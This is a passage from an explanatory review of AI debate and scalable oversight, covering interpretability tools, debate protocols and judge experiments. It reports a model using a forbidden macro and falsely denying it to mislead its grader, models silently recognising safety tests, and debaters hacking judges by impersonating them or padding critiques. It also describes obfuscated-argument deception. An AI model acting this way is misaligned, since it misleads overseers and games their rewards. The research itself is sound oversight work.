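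These results make a model's admission of an influence much stronger evidence than its denial. If a model detects 20% of injections and never reports one that didn't happen, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Alice's claim about the maker's name is a denial. It is also harder to get right, because she would have to notice both the thought of the name and its effect on her decision. Newer models may be better at this, but how well they detect artificial injections is a poor guide to how well they notice ordinary influences.

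A model may also have no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same kind of information. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Earlier studies were mixed, but if this result holds for larger models, the judge has no special reason to trust Alice's account of her behaviour over that of another model trained to predict her.

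### Translating activations into words

Other tools try to read the activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. People don't grade the descriptions, so training doesn't directly reward telling people what they already believe.

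A description can be accurate enough to rebuild most of an activation and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate. Statements that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. General themes were also more reliable than details, but leaf claims are usually details.

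Researchers can check a description of the text against the text itself, but they can't check a description of what a model believes this way. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool often detected signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without saying so. Such signs appeared on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check the tool's readings, the researchers made the tests more or less realistic, and the readings changed as expected. That supports the method in general but doesn't confirm any single reading. Test recognition also matters for reruns, because a model that recognises an audit might ignore the maker's name only while the audit lasts.

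Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper that introduced them, lists unreliability and poor calibration as important limitations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tested them on models that were keeping a word secret. A single answer named the right word 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

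At those rates, the tool would settle 194 of 1,000 leaves, about 11 of them wrongly, and leave 806 undecided. A developer could discard the undecided ones, but dishonest debaters would still seek out the 11 errors. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and infer its answer from that, as any reader could, in which case the answer would be no better evidence than the transcript.

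Karvonen and colleagues ran the test most relevant to the claim about the maker's name. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that breaks activations into labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. For Alice, such a tool might report a well-known company and a recommendation, but both would be present whether or not the name affected the recommendation.

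The same kinds of tool had done better on models that researchers had trained to hide something. In one test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them. Even the higher rate is far too low to support a verdict. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves unusual traces in the activations, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt.

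Anthropic's researchers treat these readings as leads to check by other means, and Bob could do the same. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and stated in its program that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work. In a debate, Bob couldn't prove that motive, but he could show the judge the macro and the false statement.

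## What can a protocol do when leaf verdicts are wrong or missing?

Bob won't always find something like a macro to show the judge. On many leaves the judge will have no basis for a verdict, or will be confident but wrong. Debate rules can allow for this, for instance by letting a debater argue that nobody knows the answer, or by accepting only arguments that would still hold if some verdicts were wrong. The best-developed theory starts from a simpler case, in which the judge's answers are right by definition.

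### A judge who is right by definition

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The verifier, which applies the rules of the debate, sends its questions to real people. The debaters only predict what people would say, and they can misreport their predictions.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short:

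1. Alice writes out every step of her work, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking people at most one question.

If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the verifier does little work and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

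Competition between debaters is essential here because the known methods for checking a single untrusted machine need a mathematically precise task. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how such a machine can convince a much weaker checker that its answer is correct. But the main theorems behind these methods fail if the computation has to consult a black box such as human opinion.

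People often disagree, so the paper also covers random answers, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen person each time. In its example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because its methods are clearly flawed, and she must state what share of people would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, raters vote on that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

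The number of votes needed depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's answers, which the paper measures with a number K. If K is 1, shifting the probability of every answer by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by at most one point. An average of many answers has a low K. A rule that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a high K, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of votes needed grows with K² but not with the length of the review.

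The fixed number of votes can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as printed has to estimate the share of raters to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million votes on the disputed step. A poll accurate to within five percentage points would take about 400 votes, but the proof would no longer apply.

None of this depends on whether the caffeine study has a flaw. If 75% of people see a flaw that isn't there, 75% is the correct answer in the model, and Alice would lose by saying that nobody should see one. A 50% vote on the dengue forecast could mean that the outcome is close to a coin toss or that the voters know nothing about dengue.

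Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their conclusion that the oracle will probably be flawed in practice. They leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### Arguing that nobody knows

If a debater may admit ignorance, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and the opponent may contest that admission, the protocol needs a score for a ruling of "unsettled".

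Scoring unsettled debates as draws doesn't remove the incentive to change the subject. In the earlier example, Bob raised his win rate from 10% to 30% by moving half of his debates to the dengue forecast, where the judge had to guess. If the judge instead calls those debates unsettled and gives each side half a point, Bob's average score is still 0.3.

A ruling that a leaf is unsettled has to count against the debater whose case needed it. If Bob's case needs a forecast to be true and nobody can settle it, he loses. But the same rule defeats an honest debater whose true claim depends on something nobody can prove. If the judge calls too many leaves unsettled, debate stops being useful.

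The right balance depends on how much harm a wrong ruling does compared with the good a right one does. In the earlier example of twenty vaccines, the judge always ruled that two doses were better and was right about fifteen of them. If the judge may rule only when at least 90% confident, all twenty questions stay unsettled. That avoids five wrong rulings but gives up fifteen right ones. If a wrong ruling does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the two policies are equally good. If it does more harm than that, the judge should leave the questions unsettled.

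Judges can admit ignorance only if they recognise it, and the physicists who believed in the aether did not recognise theirs. A debater that expects to convince the judge of a false answer also has no reason to say that the question is unsettled.

For forecasts, a probability is also more useful than "unsettled", because the city can act on it.

### Blocking claims that people get wrong

If researchers know that people misjudge a kind of claim, the rules could keep such claims from the judge. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block them. Suppose again that the judge is too easily impressed by large observational studies. If Bob can block leaves about such studies, Alice can't gain by steering debates towards them. She would have to defend the studies through smaller claims, such as that a laboratory confirmed the cases.

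Blocking also removes some true arguments, because large observational studies may be the only evidence on a question. The debaters will dispute which claims the rule covers. Alice might describe a study as "the clinic records of 40,000 children" to get it past the rule, and Bob might try to block a proper trial by calling it observational. Whether the claim belongs to the blocked class then becomes a new leaf that somebody has to judge.

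That ruling is easy if the class has a checkable definition. For example, the judge can look up whether researchers assigned the vaccine at random or families chose it. The ruling is much harder if the rule blocks "claims that appeal to the judge's optimism". Blocking also does nothing about errors that researchers haven't discovered.

### A budget for unknown errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for handling judges' errors when we don't know which questions they affect. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, called the error budget. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

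Bob can mark questions and replace the judge's answers with his own. This lets him correct the judge's mistakes if Alice is relying on them to defend a false claim, but it also lets him replace right answers with wrong ones if her claim is true. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice therefore wins only if her argument would survive errors on any ε of the questions.

Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice's only evidence for the vaccine is a trial. Her argument depends on a question about laboratory tests, and such questions make up 0.4% of those judges normally see. Bob marks all of them, declares the tests unreliable and wins, even if the judge would have ruled correctly for Alice.

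Now suppose Alice can also use a blood survey and hospital records, and any one of the three routes would establish her claim, so Bob has to defeat all three.

| Alice's argument | What Bob has to mark | Winner if ε is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0.4% | Bob |
| Three routes that depend on different kinds of question, each 0.4% of the total | 1.2% | Alice |
| Three routes that all depend on the same laboratory test | 0.4% | Bob |
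| Three separate routes, each with one step of a rarer kind (0.1%) | 0.3% | Bob |

Having several routes helps only if they are independent. Longer routes are weaker because Bob needs to break each route at only one step, and he will choose the step that uses the least of his budget.

These percentages also depend on which questions the developer counts, because trained debaters may steer debates towards questions that judges tend to get wrong. Suppose judges are always wrong about a kind of question that makes up 0.5% of ordinary questions but 40% of the leaves in debates. If the developer measures the budget against ordinary questions, a 1% budget is enough for Bob to mark every question of that kind. But the developer may not know how common each kind is among ordinary questions.

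If the developer instead measures the error rate over the leaves of actual debates, the judges are wrong at least 40% of the time, so the assumption that they err on at most 1% is false. A budget of 1% would let Bob correct only one in forty of their mistakes on that kind of question.

### Using a frozen copy to mark the questions

Bob can't list all the marked questions, because the list would have to cover every question anyone might ask. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob sees the main question but before the debate starts. At each leaf, Cliff says whether the question is marked. The developer resets Cliff every time, so his answers can't depend on how the debate has gone.

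The developer also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions. In a sample of 1,000, Cliff would mark about 10 questions at a marking rate of 1% and about 30 at a rate of 3%.

The drawback is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins. Deciding what to mark during the debate would be easier, but different branches of an argument can contain overlapping questions, so Bob can't simply divide his budget among the branches. A real Bob can also mark only sets of questions he can recognise, so he can't mark the judge's errors if they follow no pattern he can learn.

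Wei Dai raises a more basic objection in a comment on the post. In the example, the judge knows whether each computer program eventually stops or runs forever, which no algorithm can work out for all programs. Alice and Bob debate a program that neither of them can analyse. Bob marks every question that bears on that program. Those are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so he stays well within his budget. Alice then can't use anything the judge knows, so she wins only if she can prove the answer without the judge.

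The same problem affects the vaccine example. The table assumes that Bob has to mark whole kinds of question, such as all those about laboratory tests. If he can mark only the questions about this trial, this survey and these hospital records, he may need far less than 1% for all three routes together. Making Bob choose before he sees the main question would prevent such narrow marking, but he would then have to know the judge's errors on every subject in advance.

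Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without the right answers. Geoffrey Irving's reply addressed this question but not the program example. One of the two approaches he suggested relies on the fact that, in some fields, larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers. A developer could have such a team recheck a random sample of verdicts. If the team overturned 3 of 500, the estimated error rate would be 0.6%, although sampling error means the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Rechecking finds only the errors that more effort would correct.

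The other approach is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This sets the error budget as high as the task allows, but the judges' real error rate may be higher still, and Irving is lukewarm about the idea.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. An error rate measured on rested judges answering neutral questions may therefore be lower than the rate in a debate where Alice flatters them.

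### When neither debater can find the false step

The error budget doesn't help if Bob can't find the part of the argument to attack. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make one.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a related statement, A, that has about a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

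- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims "A" and "if A, then F" is false. If A is true, the second claim fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim fails. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves and only one is false. Bob knows that F is false, but if he picks a leaf at random, he has a 0.1% chance of catching her.

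A simpler example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its prime factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which.

A judge can't reject every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, because honest arguments can have that form too. A dishonest opponent can say of an honest argument, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." Whether the argument is sound or contains a fatal mistake, the judge finds that nearly every step checked is correct. Barnes and Christiano thought people could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied.

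Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that people can judge. Bob can then check every step, but the full argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why recursion doesn't easily fix this. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if her steps include answers that neither debater knows, and one of them is false, Bob may have to expand all 1,000, in which case the recursion doesn't save any steps.

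One remedy discussed in that post lets Bob set Alice a similar problem to which he secretly has the answer. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in a certain range, he could multiply two large primes and ask her about the product. If she fails this test, that would suggest she can't know what she claims about the first number. The remedy works for only some kinds of problem.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

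Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
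3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points from him. If they imply the opposite, she loses points to him.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the leaf, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 from the challenge, even though Bob never found the false subclaim.

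If Alice's claim and all ten subclaims are true, Bob loses points with the same probabilities. Each time, Alice says that 90% is too low, the judge agrees, and she gains 0.1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a long, tangled program may still doubt that it works, and the programmer can't easily show that the doubt is unreasonable. To win, the programmer has to supply tests that together show the program is likely to work.

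They prove that for any given Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The theorem limits the extra computation this Bob needs, but the limit includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. Ten subclaims already give a factor of about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find him.

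### Arguments that survive small errors

The protocol is harder on an honest Alice. If her true claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob can make it look false by lowering the probability of each subclaim to 90%, as he did before. He is badly wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice recovers little from him when the judge rules on one.

The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice success only if her argument is stable, as measured by a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because if each is wrong 10% of the time, the errors can be arranged so that one subclaim is always wrong. The earlier claim that most published papers support a conclusion has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them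 do. To overturn it every time, Bob would have to be off by 25 percentage points on each supporting paper.

Rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob or the judge tells the truth. A useful training signal takes on the order of ρⁿ debates, where n is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10.

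Alice also has to know the answers to all her subclaims. If she knows the truth but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects her case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting a false argument. They suggest that a proof-checking program could handle mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate could handle conclusions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

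*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the original announcement of the protocol, says that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But somebody has to know that the pieces are independent, and the three vaccine studies showed how hard that can be. The first version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrected the definition by using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

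Beth Barnes admired the technical work but wrote in a comment on the announcement that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A protocol could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had posed was how to accept long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate doesn't do this when the honest argument is unstable, and Irving agreed with her. She still sees some hope that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice, or that a better protocol could detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed.

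Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving expects him to if both are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's context or internal computations. A much stronger Alice could hide flaws from him. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so Alice could switch between two senses of a word.

### Biased judges and the first training test

Using probabilities doesn't correct a judge's bias. In another comment on the announcement, Charlie Steiner imagined people who find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. For example, such judges might accept "990 of 1,000 vaccinated children had no serious reaction" 95% of the time, but accept the equivalent claim "10 of 1,000 had a serious reaction" only 20% of the time. If Bob gives both claims the same probability, he differs from the judges by at least 37.5 percentage points on one of them. If he copies the judges,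 he contradicts himself. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she can exploit either the gap or the contradiction.

Irving replied that such a bias can make the answer wrong even if judges examine every branch of the argument, and that a protocol that imitates this examination will then be wrong too. He pointed to the error budget as one way to make a protocol more robust, but nobody has yet combined the two.

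In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks determined the verdict on each leaf.

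The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar problems, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

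Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not lead to honesty under ordinary training methods, but they don't think this refutes the protocol. The evidence for their explanation is limited, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims can't properly test the incentives. They trained the estimator directly on the judge models' labels for subclaims instead of on the protocol's zero-sum reward. The debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Models of late 2026 could probably write much better subclaims, so a new test might give a different result.

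### What the debate safety case requires of people

The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues was designed with prover-estimator debate in mind, but it still needs good human input. It requires limits on people's systematic errors about reality and on the errors of the AI model that imitates those people in most training debates. If people are wrong on 1% of leaves and the model departs from their judgment on 2%, the model could be wrong on as many as 3%.

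Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to support the claim about people. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, researchers can compare verdicts with the truth, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well. Elsewhere, researchers can at least see whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them, but this could miss biases nobody has identified. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the error rate has to be.

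For the claim about the simulated judge, their main worry is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. A developer could test whether the judge model is capable of this, which becomes more likely as judge models improve. If it is, the developer would need other evidence that it isn't doing so.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Besides blocking, they hope to improve that input by giving judges better tools and by making better choices about who judges and how many judges to use.

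To be 95% confident that judges err on less than 1% of leaves, a developer would need to test them on about 300 leaves with known answers, chosen at random from trial debates, and find no mistakes. That result would apply only to the kinds of leaf in the sample. If further training taught the debaters to steer towards different questions, the developer would have to test the judges again on a new sample.

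## What have experiments with judges shown?

To measure how often judges are right, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. They then test whether a debate leads the judges to the right answer. Researchers don't yet know whether the dengue forecast is correct, and they may never know Alice's motives, so any evidence about how judges handle such leaves is indirect.

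Failures in these experiments are easier to interpret than successes. If debate can't help a judge with a mathematics problem, where a careful reader could find the false step, it probably won't help with a claim that the judge can't check. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, starts with tasks that a program can mark. When debate does help, it may have done so only by pointing the judge to evidence, and some leaf claims have no such evidence. It therefore matters whether the judges could have checked the point that decided the question.

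Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In two later experiments, judges could not see the text and had to rely on what the debaters quoted from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, most of them experienced debaters, argued for longer about science-fiction stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations, so when they disagreed about the story, they could show the judge a sentence that the judge knew was real. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text.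 Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over asking the judge directly. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, not from checking claims better.

### People who start with the wrong belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 to test judges with strong views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Each judge gave an opinion and then questioned GPT-4o. In debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides, while in consultancy a single copy argued for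 the right answer half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accept the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges who accepted the consensus switched from the wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions, in both debate and consultancy. But they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and only 8.6% of debates. Hearing an opposing debater seems to have protected them from a persuasive adviser who was wrong.

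The judges' confidence was less impressive. Their Brier score after a debate was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. After consultancy it was worse, at 0.335.

These judges could in principle have checked the decisive point, because it was in a published article and the researchers gave the debaters sources to cite. A debate about masks in 2020, before anyone had done the relevant studies, would have been closer to the problem of uncheckable leaves.

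The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues gave judges less material. It involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes these never existed is also likely to believe the false claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers recruited people so that about half held a false general belief of this kind.

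The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but made judges more confident.

The improvement after debate, from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, is statistically significant. But part of it could have occurred even if the debates had only unsettled people, because a group that starts at 41% and then guesses at random will rise to about 50%. The final score of 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than chance. Another group answered a different question about the same topic after the debate and was right 58.4% of the time, which was also not significantly above chance.

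A judge could have settled the aircraft question with an encyclopaedia, but the debate gave judges only the assertions of two AI models. The result is therefore some evidence that people can tell which side is better supported without checking the claims. The evidence is weaker because Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and no subject expert verified them.

### When judges can check but don't check well

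In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already knew which answer the AI preferred. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. An early OpenAI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. Everyone could then question the model but not consult other sources.

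Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%. The two-sided arguments made no significant difference overall. They did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis they had not planned.

Participants who overcame a wrong answer often did so without knowing the subject. In 40 of 72 such conversations, they caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the truth from several of its replies. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer this time. Finding contradictions would help much less against a model whose false answers are consistent.

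In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. One question asked for the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, so a dictionary would have largely settled it.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have treated any detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave of the study did not remove the effect. The half of participants who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who never saw an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher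 than all 106 participants who had seen one.

These judges could have checked the decisive point, but many evidently did not check it well. The result also gives developers a reason to hide from judges which side of a debate the model would choose by itself. This may be difficult if the question is whether the model is safe, because the judges can guess its answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. People could have gained much of the benefit by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. For a leaf claim that nobody can check, this strategy would mean always believing the AI.

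Participants never judged a full debate, so the experiments do not show that debate fails. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say in *Confirmation Bias*, the published version, that their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They want future tests to include a tougher comparison, a form of consultancy in which the single adviser chooses its own answer. In the studies by Michael, Rahman and Carro, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with an adviser who is usually right.

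### AI models in the judge's seat

AI judges would have to decide most training debates, so it matters whether they respond to debate as people do. Carro and colleagues tested several models on the same set of topics. The results below are for judges that were not told to adopt a particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
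| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy and might reduce it. They could also check the debaters' claims against what they had learned, which people unfamiliar with the topics could not do. Gemma, a much smaller model, scored well above chance before the debate and slightly below chance after hearing two persuasive debaters.

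The researchers also told AI judges to start from a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, a model instructed to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a judge that actually holds it. The prompt included instructions both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

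Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges that did not imitate anyone. The contrast suggests that developers should test the judge they plan to use.

Elasky and colleagues examined what AI judges do with an objection. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they could in principle check everything. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. As described earlier, critics helped with three of the five pairs of models, and transcripts suggest why they did not help with the other two. Qwen3.5-35B had done some checking of its own in 98% of its correct verdicts after debates. Adding a critic made gpt-oss-20B check less often,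 with the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking falling from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debates.

Even a judge that appears to check may mostly follow the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports in a June 2026 update that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of cases it judged correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fell on harder problems, which would explain some of the gap, but the researchers suspect that the judge often approved whatever the critic said. If so, the method works only as long as the critic is reliable, and nobody can tell whether the critic is reliable on a leaf that humans cannot check.

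After the update added mathematics, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. In one of the five, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 on mathematics after debates and 0.682 after consultancy, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no arguments for or against it. Debate may therefore have undone the harm from one-sided persuasion without otherwise improving the model's accuracy.

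A commenter on the update objected that this measure could favour debate and that the set-up was not really adversarial, because the critic could agree with the solution. The researchers accepted the second point. To answer the first, they recalculated their results using J, the quantity Rad and colleagues use to predict whether training spreads right or wrong answers. Their figures imply that debate raised J by about 0.29 for Qwen3.5-35B on programming tasks. Wrong answers should then disappear faster in training, but only if the judge's error rates stay fixed.

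### What happens when training exploits the judge

A judge's error rate can change during training if the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as judge hacking. Google DeepMind researchers measured this in an August 2026 paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. The judge stayed the same throughout, and it solved about two thirds of the problems correctly on its own.

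In the debate version, the trained model wrote a solution as Alice and argued as Bob that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If Alice won six votes, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers kept the answer key out of the debate training and used it only to measure the results.

| What decided Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
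| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain was small in absolute terms, and the researchers attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy then fell while the rewards kept rising, whereas with a critic it stayed near its peak. Developers could avoid the fall by stopping training at the peak, but they would need an answer key to know when that was.

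Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. But a short limit can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake, and explaining why evidence is weak may take more words than explaining why a sum is wrong.

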